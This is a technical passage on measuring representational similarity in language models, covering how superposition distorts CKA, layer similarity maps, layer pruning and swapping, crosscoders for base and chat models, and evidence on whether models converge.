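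Even a complete recording may have a similar problem. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Two models could then learn the same features but combine them differently. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) studies how this affects similarity scores. If a neuron in one model represents a single feature, and its best match in the other model mixes n independent features equally, their correlation is 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features.

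Longon and colleagues confirmed that such differences arise in small artificial networks, which had to represent 64 known features with 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Two networks trained from different seeds arranged their shared features differently. They then trained an SAE on each network and matched SAE features instead of neurons. This raised the matching score sharply for networks with 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it for those with 8, perhaps because the two 8-neuron networks had learned different features.

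This example involves matching single neurons, but CKA, RSA and regression are affected too. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) considers two layers of m neurons that mix the same n independent features in unrelated random ways. With many inputs, their CKA is approximately m/(m + n), the same formula as for sampled coordinates. Two layers that each pack the same 1,000 features into 39 neurons would score about 0.04. If only eight features are active at a time, recovering all 1,000 features from the activations becomes possible at roughly 39 neurons. CKA can therefore be close to 0 even when both layers retain almost all the information about the features.

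Superposition can also reverse a ranking. If each layer has 1,000 features and the two share a fraction u of them, the same calculation gives

$$\text{CKA} \approx u\,\sqrt{\frac{m_a}{m_a+1000}\cdot\frac{m_b}{m_b+1000}}$$

A layer of 300 neurons and a layer of 100 neurons with identical features score 0.14, while two layers of 300 neurons that share only 70% of their features score higher, at 0.16. Liu and colleagues found reversals like this in simulations.

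The formula assumes that the features are uncorrelated and that the two layers mix them in unrelated ways. Layers of one language model share a residual stream, so the effect should be much weaker between them than between separately trained models.

The evidence from real networks is limited to image models. Longon and colleagues compared pairs of networks trained from different seeds. Matching SAE features instead of neurons raised the score at both tested layers of a vision transformer and at a deep layer of a convolutional network, but lowered it at a middle layer of the convolutional network. In regressions, one network's SAE features generally predicted the other network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. Predicting SAE features from SAE features worked worse, probably because the errors of the two SAEs add up.

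Liu and colleagues tested hundreds of pairs of layers from image models and found that SAE features usually predicted the other model's activations better than the raw activations did. But they trained the SAEs on both layers at once, partly to reconstruct each layer from the other, which gives the SAE features an advantage unrelated to superposition. SAEs can also learn different features from the same data, so comparing SAE features is a useful second test but doesn't replace comparing activations.

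### A high score for a lost ability

Faumi and Sumanathilaka compared GPT-2 with its smaller copy, DistilGPT-2, on two tasks for which earlier studies had identified the attention heads responsible, so they could check whether similar activations meant similar behaviour. DistilGPT-2 has six layers instead of 12, so they paired each of its layers with the GPT-2 layer at about the same relative depth. On children's stories, unbiased CKA averaged 0.92 over the six pairs and was 0.79 for the last pair.

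The first task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the park. Ben gave a ball to". GPT-2 ranked the right name above the wrong one 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing. The attention patterns of some DistilGPT-2 heads correlated at 0.44–0.78 with those of the GPT-2 heads that normally supply the name, but none of these DistilGPT-2 heads attended selectively to the right name.

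In the other task, the model has to complete a range of years with a later year. DistilGPT-2 kept 88% of GPT-2's performance, and the attention pattern of one of its heads had a correlation of 0.945 with that of GPT-2's main comparison head. The ability survived in this task, where the correlation was very high, but not in the first task, where the correlations were moderate. Both tasks shared one set of layer scores, so the scores could not distinguish the two cases. The scores also came from stories rather than the task prompts, which may have hidden a difference that matters only for those prompts.

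### What to report with a similarity score

A paper should state the recording site, the width of each layer, what a row is, how many rows there are and how many documents they come from. It should also specify the version of the measure. "CKA" could mean the ordinary or the unbiased estimator, with a linear kernel or a Gaussian kernel of some bandwidth. For CCA, the paper should state whether the score averages the correlations or their squares, and for SVCCA, how many directions remain after the cut-off. It should also report any centring, standardising or removal of rows.

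A paper should report the similarity score with a permutation baseline and an interval computed by resampling documents, and should state what was shuffled for the baseline. Readers also need a reference for judging how large a difference is. For comparisons between models, the score between two training runs with different seeds is a good reference, as in the tests by Ding and colleagues. Within one model, scores for neighbouring and distant layers can serve the same purpose.

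Readers could detect many of the failures above if a paper also reported the score without the longest vectors and a score from a measure that gives weak directions more weight, such as the Procrustes angle or, with enough inputs, CCA. If the conclusion depends on a difference in behaviour, researchers should measure that behaviour directly.

A report can give all this in a few lines, as in this invented example: "Unbiased linear CKA between the residual stream after layers 10 and 20 (width 4,096) was 0.97, with a 95% interval of 0.95–0.98. We used one random token from each of 20,000 Wikipedia articles and subtracted the column means. Shuffling the articles gave 0.00. Without the 40 longest vectors, the score was 0.58." The last score shows that 40 tokens account for much of the similarity, which readers couldn't tell from the 0.97 alone.

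## Which layers of one model resemble each other, and whether they are interchangeable

Computing a similarity score for every pair of layers in a model gives a square table, which researchers usually draw as a heatmap. These maps often contain long runs of layers that look nearly identical. To test whether the model could do without some of them, researchers have deleted layers, copied one over another and swapped them. High similarity between layers does not reliably predict how much damage these changes cause.

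### How to read a similarity map

Each row and column of the map stands for a layer, and each cell holds the similarity score for one pair of layers. The cells on the diagonal compare each layer with itself, so they are always 1. With a symmetric measure such as CKA, the halves on either side of the diagonal are mirror images.

The map below comes from an artificial model in which no two layers do related work. Its embedding and the updates from its layers are all independent of one another and equally spread in every direction. After layer i, the residual stream is the sum of i + 1 of these parts. A later layer j has the same parts plus some new ones, so with many inputs linear CKA is

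$$\frac{(i+1)^2}{(i+1)(j+1)} = \frac{i+1}{j+1}$$

| Layer | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 21 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1 |

Layers 20 and 21 score 0.95 because 21 of the 22 parts in the later stream are already in the earlier one. Layers 5 and 6 score only 0.86, so the bright band along the diagonal widens with depth. Every map of a residual stream contains some version of this pattern, and it is not evidence of whether neighbouring layers do the same work.

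Other features are more informative because the running sum alone doesn't produce them. A square with sharp edges means that several consecutive layers are alike and that the stream changes abruptly before and after them, unless a few extreme tokens cause the similarity. If layers 9 and 11 are more like each other than either is like layer 10, layer 11 has probably removed something that layer 10 added. A colour scale that runs from 0.95 to 1 can make tiny differences look like boundaries.

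### Comparing the updates

We can find out whether two layers do similar work by comparing their updates, which are what each layer adds to the residual stream. In the artificial model, CKA between any two updates is correctly 0.

It's better to record the attention and MLP outputs directly than to compute a layer's update by subtracting the stream before it from the stream after it. In bf16, numbers between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart, so subtracting two stored values of that size can lose a small update completely. Some models, such as OLMo 3, normalise each block's output before adding it to the stream, so in these models the recording has to come after the normalisation.

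Cosine similarity between two layers' updates shows whether the layers push a token's vector in the same direction. CKA shows whether the updates distinguish the same inputs, even if the layers write to different parts of the residual stream.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* reports that in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, layers in the second half contribute much less than those in the first. Such small updates alone would make the later layers look very similar on an ordinary similarity map.

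### Maps of real models

Layer-by-layer comparisons of transformers go back at least to 2019, when Voita and colleagues used PWCCA to follow how token vectors change with depth in models trained for translation and language modelling. Many later papers compare each layer's input with its output. *FoldGPT* (2024) reports a cosine similarity above 0.9 for most intermediate layers, and above 0.8 across several consecutive layers, in LLaMA-2-7B and Gemma-2B, and concludes that most intermediate layers play a minimal role. But layers can make sizeable changes even at these similarities. If a layer's update is at right angles to its input, a cosine of 0.9 means the update is 48% as long as the input. For several layers together, a cosine of 0.8 means the combined update is 75% as long.

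Goel and colleagues drew CKA maps for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To find boundaries, they compared whole rows of the map. If M is the map and N the number of layers, the jump between layer l and the next is

$$\delta_l = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \left(M_{l+1,\,j} - M_{l,\,j}\right)^2}$$

A large jump means the two layers relate differently to the rest of the model. Qwen's map had more of these boundaries, with two large blocks in the middle. In Llama, nearly all layers except the first and last were alike.

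A jump also needs a baseline, and is more convincing if it stands out from the jumps just before and after it. In a 32-layer version of the artificial model, δ is 0.69 between layers 1 and 2 and 0.19 between layers 19 and 20, although nothing special happens at either place. The maps come from the same 32 averaged rows per layer as the entropy scores. If those averages put all the first tokens in the same row, massive activations could explain much of the similarity in Llama.

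Goel and colleagues used the maps to refine their choice of three layers for speculative decoding. One method chose layers by matrix entropy alone, and another considered only candidate layers with large jumps. The table gives the average number of tokens that the large model accepted at each step, in the setting with a smaller set of drafts and no random sampling:

| Method of choosing three layers | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
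|---|---|---|
| Fixed positions near the start, middle and end | 4.20 | 4.64 |
| Entropy | 4.29 | 4.59 |
| Entropy and CKA jumps | 4.24 | 4.52 |

The methods ranked in the same order in all four settings that Goel and colleagues tried. Adding CKA made the choice of layers slightly worse each time, and on Llama neither method beat the fixed positions. However, a single well-chosen layer in Llama worked almost as well as three, with 4.58 accepted tokens. This result fits the maps, as one would expect if the layers carry much the same information.

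Lee and colleagues made a much more detailed map, with a separate row for each of 11 sites per layer. The sites include the attention and MLP outputs, so part of the map compares the updates that layers add to the stream. But seven of the 11 are normalised copies of the stream or linear functions of those copies, such as queries and keys. At these sites, neighbouring layers still resemble each other because their streams do.

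They then reduced the map to one number per site. They kept only the largest 10% of scores in each row and measured how similar the resulting rows were. From these similarities they built a random walk that moves mostly between similar sites. The main pattern of this walk gives each site a coordinate. Sites have similar coordinates if the walk moves easily between them. They averaged these coordinates over the 11 sites in each layer to get one value per layer.

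This summary was better than the CKA scores themselves for finding layers to copy into another model. Lee and colleagues also chose spans of the same width where each site's CKA scores, or the weights, changed most between the base and reasoning-trained models. Copying those spans gave lower average accuracy than copying the span chosen from the summary, in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark. But the summary involves several choices, including the 10% cut-off, and the selected span also depended on the input texts.

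The similarity between a model's layers can also change during training. In OLMo 3 7B, layers 8–14 became less similar to the rest of the model during training on reasoning. The layers above them became more similar to each other, and the layers below became less so. Most of these changes in CKA seem modest, since the colour scale in the paper's plot stops at 0.06 in either direction.

### The same layers under different system prompts

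CKA can also compare a layer's activations under different instructions. Usama and Chang did this with 20 system prompts. On average across prompts, CKA fell below their cut-off of 0.95 in about 4% of layers in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, 20% in Qwen-2.5-72B, 64% in LLaMA-3.1-70B and 69% in OLMo-2-7B. The layers below the cut-off formed continuous bands.

Prompts that asked for a more unusual style changed more layers. A prompt to answer as a Shakespearean actor changed 61% of layers on average, compared with 36% for a kindergarten teacher. Safety prompts changed very few layers, and length doesn't explain this, because they were slightly longer than the persona prompts.

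The cut-off of 0.95 is reasonable, but it is about 16 standard deviations below the average, not 300 as the paper claims. Comparing halves of the data under identical prompts gave an average CKA of 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. A bigger concern is that each score is computed from the tokens of one query and only then averaged over queries. Ordinary CKA is biased upwards with so few tokens, and the streams also share the same query embeddings, so the method may miss some real changes.

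Restrictive safety prompts and the prompt "You have no restrictions" produced almost the same CKA curve over depth, with an average correlation of 0.997. Usama and Chang conclude that the two kinds of prompt use the same pathways, but the curves measure only how far each layer moved from its state without a prompt. If one prompt added a small change to the activations and the other subtracted it, the curves would still be nearly identical.

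They also tested whether the changed layers affect behaviour. While a model answered coding questions with a system prompt, they replaced the activations of its five most changed layers with those from a run without the prompt, then did the same with the five least changed layers. They measured how much each replacement shifted the share of output lines that looked like code. Replacing the activations of the most changed layers had a larger effect in 16 of the 17 models. In the three largest models, it shifted the share by more than 0.42, compared with less than 0.03 for the least changed layers.

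This supports the idea that CKA finds layers where a prompt has an effect. But the result partly follows from the test's design, because replacing activations that hardly differ can't have much effect. A stricter test would make changes of the same size in both groups of layers.

### Removing layers that change little

If a layer barely changes the stream, deleting it might do little harm. The most common measure of this is the Block Influence score, which *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) defines as

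$$\text{BI}_i = 1 - \text{average of } \frac{x_i \cdot x_{i+1}}{\lVert x_i \rVert\,\lVert x_{i+1} \rVert}$$

where xᵢ and xᵢ₊₁ are a token's vectors before and after layer i, and the average runs over tokens. A score of 0 means that the layer leaves every vector's direction unchanged. *ShortGPT* (2024), which introduced the score, removed the layers with the lowest values. This cut a model's parameters by about 25% while keeping up to about 90% of its performance.

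Some layers are dispensable, possibly because many of their heads attend mainly to the start token. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* found that most of these heads are in deeper layers and that removing them left accuracy close to the original.

However, a layer can have a low Block Influence score and still be indispensable, because the score averages over tokens and can hide an essential change to one of them. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP of layer 2 creates the massive activations at the first token, and the model's predictions become very poor without them. Yet even if this turned the first token's vector by 90 degrees, it would raise the layer's score by only about 0.002 in a text of 512 tokens.

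### Copying and swapping

Deleting, copying and swapping layers test different things. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compares copying, in which one layer's weights overwrite another's, with swapping, in which two layers exchange places and both still run. After each change, Garcia measures the KL divergence between the original and modified models' next-token probabilities, which is 0 if the predictions stay the same. Either layer can be copied over the other, so Garcia uses the larger of the two divergences.

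The tests can give different results for the same pair of layers. Suppose layer A always adds (1, 0) to the stream and layer B always adds (0, 1). Together they add (1, 1) in either order, so swapping them has no effect. Copying A over B gives (2, 0) and deleting B gives (1, 0), so both changes lose B's contribution. More generally, swapping two neighbouring layers is harmless if neither depends much on what the other adds, while copying one over the other is harmless if both do nearly the same thing.

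In 2024, Lad and colleagues deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones, and described language models as remarkably robust. Garcia found that this depends heavily on the model and the test. In Llama-3.1-8B, 27 of the 31 neighbouring pairs had a copy distance below 0.05, and the lowest was 0.005, for layers 11 and 12. In Qwen3-8B, no pair had a copy distance below 0.10. In Llama, swapping layers always changed the predictions less than copying did, and in Pythia models the gap between the two tests grew during training.

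The copy distances are consistent with the CKA maps of Goel and colleagues, in which Llama's layers were more alike than Qwen's, although the Qwen models differed in size. Garcia also used fewer and shorter prompts for Llama than for Qwen, so the comparison between them is approximate.

Garcia's figures for GPT-2 Medium need more caution. For layers 4 and 5, Garcia reports an average divergence of 0.036 in the worse copying direction but 0.001 over both directions. The average of two positive numbers can't be less than half the larger one, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or measure something else.

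### Which layers can go

Garcia also used several scores to choose which layers to remove, without retraining. The table gives the increase in perplexity on about 5,000 words from WikiText. The SLEB method removes layers one at a time and uses calibration text to check the effect on the model's output.

| Basis for choosing layers | Qwen3-8B, 1 layer | 3 layers | 5 layers | Llama-3.1-8B, 1 layer | 3 layers | 5 layers |
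|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap test | 2.5% | 10.2% | 45.4% | 9.2% | 40.3% | 85.0% |
| Copy test | 11.2% | 48.1% | 116.5% | 9.2% | 39.1% | 84.7% |
| Block Influence | 2.5% | 20.3% | 259.8% | 24.1% | 489.5% | 764.7% |
| CKA | 9.6% | 24.3% | – | – | – | – |
| SLEB | 2.5% | 11.2% | 46.2% | 9.2% | 28.3% | 57.2% |
| One random choice | 6.6% | 17.2% | – | 20.2% | 40.4% | 142.1% |

Block Influence, the swap test and SLEB all selected layer 17 as the best single layer to remove from Qwen3-8B, and removing it degraded performance by only 2.5%. CKA selected layer 7 instead. Removing the layers CKA selected did more harm than removing random ones, though each random figure comes from a single draw.

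Block Influence scores and the damage from removing layers disagree most in Llama. Removing the three layers selected using Block Influence (2, 3 and 5) increased perplexity almost sixfold, while removing layers 14, 19 and 22, which had changed the stream more, increased it by 40%. Similarly, in Qwen, removing the five layers with the lowest scores increased perplexity by 260%, while removing layers at least five positions apart, including some with higher scores, increased it by only 61%. A rerun gave 138% instead of 260%, so the exact size of that increase is uncertain, but removing the spaced layers still did less damage.

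The swap test did well on Qwen, but it isn't a dependable rule either. For three and five layers, the table gives the better of two versions of the test, and the other version degraded the model by 15.3% and 55.1%. The methods' ranking reversed when Garcia removed five layers from Pythia-1.4B, where Block Influence degraded the model by 187%, the swap test by 378% and SLEB by 659%. The example with layers A and B shows that layers can be safe to swap without being safe to delete. The swap test may work mainly because swapping two small updates has little effect.

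Replacing one layer with a copy of another does less damage in Llama than in Qwen, but removing a layer does more. This can happen when a model depends on two layers that do nearly the same thing. If each adds the same vector g, copying one over the other still adds 2g in total. Deleting one leaves only g, and later layers were trained to work with 2g.

Deleting several layers also does more damage than the sum of the single-layer results suggests. In GPT-2 Medium, removing layers 5, 13 and 15 individually raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%, or 17% in total, but removing all three raised it by 22.3%. Measuring the model's output again after every deletion is therefore safer. This takes fairly little compute, because trying each remaining layer of a 32-layer model requires at most 32 runs over a small set of texts.

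### Multiple-choice questions and multi-step problems

A model can lose the ability to reason through a problem and still score acceptably on perplexity and multiple-choice tests. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies, including Gromov and colleagues (2024), in which models kept over 80% of their original multiple-choice accuracy after losing 20–25% of their layers. Performance fell much more on problems that require a written solution.

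Guessing explains part of the difference. Suppose a model scores 65% on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%. If it keeps 80% of its accuracy, it scores 52%, and its lead over guessing falls from 40 points to 27, a loss of about a third. Guessing almost never solves a word problem with a numerical answer, so scores on those problems can fall close to zero.

Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from several chat models, choosing them by Block Influence or starting from the end. They then retrained the shortened models on answers that the original models had written. Llama-3.1-8B with layers chosen by Block Influence recovered 91.4% of its original accuracy on tests of knowledge and common sense, but at best only 63.4% on tasks that required it to write text or code. (This recovery also suggests that the collapse in Garcia's experiment is not inevitable with Block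 Influence, although Garcia did no retraining.)

They also retrained all the weights of shortened models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and tested the models on new problems from the same set:

| Model | Original accuracy | Shortened | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | – | 11.3% |

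Even training on the very task used for the test did not restore the original accuracy.

Removing one layer at a time showed where the problems came from. Removing some layers, such as early ones in Qwen and some deeper ones in Llama, had almost no effect. Removing others sharply reduced performance in maths or coding but hardly affected summaries of news articles. Without layer 23, for instance, Qwen made many more errors with brackets in code.

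Removing layers can damage a model's ability to calculate, even when it doesn't have to write a long answer. Shrestha and colleagues asked 200 questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only the first token of the answer, so that repetition or losing track of a long answer couldn't explain the errors. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama caused large drops in accuracy. In one written solution, a shortened model set up a problem correctly but multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364.

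Small drops in arithmetic accuracy matter more in long solutions. If a model gets each calculation right 90% of the time and a problem needs ten, it will get all of them right only 35% of the time. Perplexity on ordinary text may barely change, because few tokens depend on arithmetic. If one token in 200 depends on it, and the loss on that token rises by 3 nats, perplexity increases by about 1.5%.

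This may explain an apparent conflict with *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, which found that skipping layers in the second half of a model affected later computation and the output much less than skipping earlier ones. The paper also found no evidence that models use greater depth to combine more intermediate results on multi-step questions. A late layer can still be essential for a few calculations while having little effect on most predictions.

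Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that knowledge lies mainly in lower layers and reasoning in higher ones. They compared quick answers with step-by-step answers in 15 models. On average, reasoning raised accuracy by 19 points in mathematics and lowered it by 3 points in political science. This helps explain why a model can lose much of its reasoning and still do well on factual questions. But the division doesn't fit every model. Shrestha and colleagues found that removing deeper layers from Qwen caused frequent arithmetic errors, while in Llama the errors came from removing layers near the middle.

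More training may not fully repair the damage from removing layers. Shrestha and colleagues tested a public version of Llama-3.1-8B with half its layers removed, which had then been trained on about 94 billion tokens. After further training on the original model's answers, it solved 23.9% of GSM8K problems, about half the original model's accuracy, and still did poorly on simple arithmetic. The model's developers reported stronger results after additional training on maths, code and instructions, so the model may recover with enough suitable data.

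## Comparing the layers of different models

Comparing two models requires first deciding how to pair their layers. Layer 10 of a 32-layer model might correspond to layer 10 of an 80-layer model, to layer 25, which is equally far through the network, or to no single layer. CKA and similar measures can compare layers with different widths and coordinates, but they don't determine which layers correspond.

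### Which layers to pair

Pairing layers with the same number works for models of the same design. For models of different depth, the usual choice is relative depth. With layers numbered from 0, layer i of a model with n_A layers goes with layer j of a model with n_B layers, where

$$j \approx i\,\frac{n_B-1}{n_A-1}$$

Faumi and Sumanathilaka tried both methods on GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, which has half as many layers. The last layer of DistilGPT-2 had a CKA of 0.79 with the last layer of GPT-2, but only 0.314 with the GPT-2 layer of the same number. The lower score is poor evidence that the smaller model lost anything, because it compares the end of one network with the middle of the other.

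Another approach compares each layer with every layer of the other model and keeps the highest score. This needs no assumption about which depths correspond, but the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Suppose two models are unrelated, and the scores for their pairs of layers vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest score would average 0.026 for two 12-layer models (144 pairs) and 0.037 for two 80-layer models (6,400 pairs). Scores for neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real effect is smaller, but it still makes deeper models look more alike. A permutation baseline has to include the same search for the highest score, or it will be too low.

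Averaging over all pairs of layers avoids the search, but a model can then score below 1 against itself because its layers differ from one another. Potter and colleagues compared 23 models in 276 pairs, including each model paired with itself, and the model phi-4 scored 0.92 against itself with this average. Averaging each layer's best match instead gives exactly 1. The lowest score, for the 4B and 12B chat versions of Gemma 3, was 0.106 when averaging over all pairs and 0.288 when averaging the best matches.

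### The same design with different seeds

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, studied five copies of GPT-2 medium that differed only in their random seed. They looked for MLP neurons that respond to the same inputs in every copy. For each of the 98,304 neurons in one copy, they searched all the neurons of another copy for the highest correlation over 100 million tokens. They then repeated the search after mixing the neurons within each layer at random. A neuron's excess correlation is the difference between the two results, averaged over the other four copies:

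$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\right)$$

Here ρ is the correlation with neuron j of copy m, and ρ̄ is the correlation with the j-th random mixture. Both terms use the highest of the same number of values, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the bias caused by searching for the highest value.

Only 1,253 neurons (1.27%) had an excess correlation above 0.5, although the paper also gives the share as 1.23%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.5 cut-off has no principled basis.

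These "universal" neurons are usually inactive but occasionally respond strongly. Many have a clear meaning. For example, some respond to a particular letter, and the search found such neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. A neuron's best match tended to lie at a similar depth, which supports pairing layers by number when models differ only in their seed.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five more GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became steadily more common, especially in deeper layers. Over 80% were still universal at later stages. Disabling them significantly worsened the models' predictions.

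Even if few neurons match, two copies could still hold the same information, spread over different combinations of neurons. CKA allows for this, but CKA scores can also be low. *Unraveling Syntax* reports CKA for small transformers trained on an artificial grammar similar to Python's, averaged over all 435 pairs of 30 seeds. In two-layer models, the average was about 0.25 for attention and 0.54 for the MLP. In four-layer models, the averages were 0.25 and 0.47. First training the two-layer models on part of the grammar for 20 epochs raised the attention score to 0.30 and lowered the MLP score to 0.51.

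These models are tiny, so the figures may not hold for large ones. But they show that a CKA of 0.3 between two unrelated models isn't necessarily low. That depends on how it compares with the CKA between two seeds of the same model at the same site.

### A teacher and its distilled copy

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilGPT-2 is especially close to its teacher, GPT-2, because its six layers started as copies of every other GPT-2 layer. The two models began with the same coordinates, so cosine similarity between their activations is meaningful. That similarity averaged 0.977 when layers were paired by relative depth, though large constant coordinates could account for much of it.

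Pairing layers by relative depth also gives higher similarity on other measurements. The attention patterns of paired heads had an average cosine similarity of 0.894 when Faumi and Sumanathilaka paired layers by relative depth, and 0.631 when they paired them by number. They also applied SAEs trained on GPT-2 to both models and correlated the values of each feature. The correlation was about 0.53 in the middle and late layers paired by relative depth, and 0.086 between layer 5 of each model. Even with relative depth, the features correlate much less strongly than the CKA scores of 0.79 or more might suggest.

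The paper's overall CKA averages are harder to compare, because the average for layers matched by number (0.752) covers three pairs, while the average for layers matched by relative depth (0.921) covers six. It is also not entirely clear which layers were paired, since the paper's formula matches the student's layers 3 and 4 with the teacher's layers 6 and 8, but its list of CKA pairs has layers 7 and 9. Reporting the exact pairs avoids this confusion.

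### A base model and its fine-tuned version

Fine-tuning changes the weights but not the number of layers, and it usually leaves the coordinates much as they were. A researcher can therefore subtract the base model's vector from the fine-tuned model's vector for the same token at the same layer, then average over n tokens:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{\text{tuned}} - h_i^{\text{base}}\right)$$

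Suppose fine-tuning moves every vector by 5 in one shared direction and by 20 in a random direction that differs for each token. Averaging these shifts over 10,000 independent tokens reduces the random part to about 0.2 and leaves the shared part at 5. CKA would miss the shared part because it subtracts each layer's mean.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) argues that training on a narrow subject leaves recognisable traces in activation differences. One way to look for a trace is to multiply the difference, δ, by the unembedding matrix and see which tokens score highest.

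Comparing a base model with its chat version only on web text can hide the effects of chat training. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-9B by checking whether each text had the same nearest neighbours in both models' activations. Corresponding layers matched well at every depth on web text, but the later layers were much less alike on prompts that test whether a model follows instructions.

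### Crosscoders

An average difference doesn't reveal which features are new. Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024, and McDougall and colleagues describe them as SAEs trained on activations from several sites joined together. The sites can be layers of one model or, as here, the same layer of two models. A crosscoder for a base model B and a chat model C works as follows:

1. Both models read the same text, and the program joins their two vectors for each token, x_B and x_C, into one long vector.
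2. An encoder turns this long vector into a list of feature values f, most of which are zero.
3. Each feature j has two directions, one for each model. The crosscoder rebuilds x_B by adding up the base directions, each multiplied by its feature's value, and rebuilds x_C from the chat directions in the same way.
4. Training reduces the errors in both reconstructions while keeping few features active.

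After training, the researcher compares the lengths of each feature's two directions. If the lengths are similar, both models use the feature. If the base model's direction has length zero, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model.

The usual way to keep few features active is an L1 penalty, which makes the quantity to minimise

$$\lVert x_B-\hat x_B\rVert^2+\lVert x_C-\hat x_C\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^B\rVert+\lVert d_j^C\rVert\right)$$

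where x̂ is a reconstruction, d_j is a feature's direction in one model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that this penalty can make shared features look new in the chat model. For example, suppose a feature always has the value 1 when active, λ is 1, and the feature's true contribution has length 0.4 in the base model and 2 in the chat model. For a contribution of length a, the best length d minimises (a − d)² + d, so d is a − 0.5, or zero if a is below 0.5. The chat direction gets length 1.5 and the base direction gets length 0, so the feature seems exclusive to the chat model, although the base model uses it at a fifth of the strength.

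The crosscoder can also split one shared feature into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature. The L1 penalty is the same either way because it adds up the same two lengths. The paper found pairs of supposedly exclusive features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

Many of the features that seemed chat-only in its L1 crosscoder were artefacts of these kinds. The BatchTopK method instead keeps a fixed number of the strongest feature values in each batch and sets the rest to zero. It doesn't shrink weak directions, and splitting a feature takes up two of those values instead of one. The crosscoder trained this way had almost none of these problems. Its features could still vary between random seeds, as SAE features do, so a feature that appears in several crosscoders is better evidence of a real change.

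### Layers of unrelated models

Wolfram and Schein compared 24 open-weight models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters from five companies. They gave each model 2,048 texts, mostly news articles, and recorded the last token's vector after every layer. They scored each pair of layers by the share of each text's 10 nearest neighbours that the two layers had in common, which would be about 0.5% by chance.

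In one example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of a text's 10 neighbours. Layer 30 of the Llama model and layer 40 of the Gemma model shared six. Yet layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model shared none. The two models seem to go through a similar sequence of arrangements, each different from the ones before it.

The agreement may be less remarkable than it looks, because many of the seven shared neighbours ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Each row represents a text by its last token, so some layers may have been grouping texts by how they end. Wolfram and Schein found no such pattern in the later layers, but they note that there could be one.

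Across all the models, the most similar layers were at roughly the same relative depth, and middle layers were as similar across models as early and late ones. The early layers of Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, matched those of Mistral-7B, which has 32, almost one to one. But a long run of Llama's middle layers corresponded to just a few of Mistral's, so pairing the two models' layers strictly by relative depth would mismatch many of them.

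To test the pattern, Wolfram and Schein compared scores near the diagonal of each grid of layer pairs with the scores elsewhere. They used a bootstrap that moves five-by-five blocks of cells, because neighbouring cells aren't independent. Scores near the diagonal were significantly higher for every pair of models (largest p-value 0.0048). But for an 80-layer and a 32-layer model, their definition of "near the diagonal" includes 61% of the grid, so for that pair the test does little more than confirm that early layers of one model don't resemble late layers of the other.

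The pattern also depends on the input. It appeared for film reviews but was less regular for some other kinds of text. When one model was given English books and the other their German translations, agreement was lower and only a weak diagonal remained, with the best matches in the middle layers.

### Do models converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as vision and language models get larger, they measure the distance between inputs in increasingly similar ways. In their view, models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms.

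*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", while noting that researchers disagree about what the models converge to. But some of this evidence comes from raw similarity scores, which can rise with model size for reasons unrelated to convergence. Larger models have wider layers, which can increase the small-sample bias of ordinary CKA. They also have more layers, which raises the highest score in the grid.

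Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the comparison with permutation baselines in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. According to the summary of their results in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the upward trend in similarity with model size largely disappeared for CKA, SVCCA and Procrustes distance, but remained for measures based on nearest neighbours. As models grew, they increasingly had the same inputs as neighbours, but the distances between those neighbours did not become more alike. Gröger and colleagues therefore limit the claim of convergence to local neighbourhoods.

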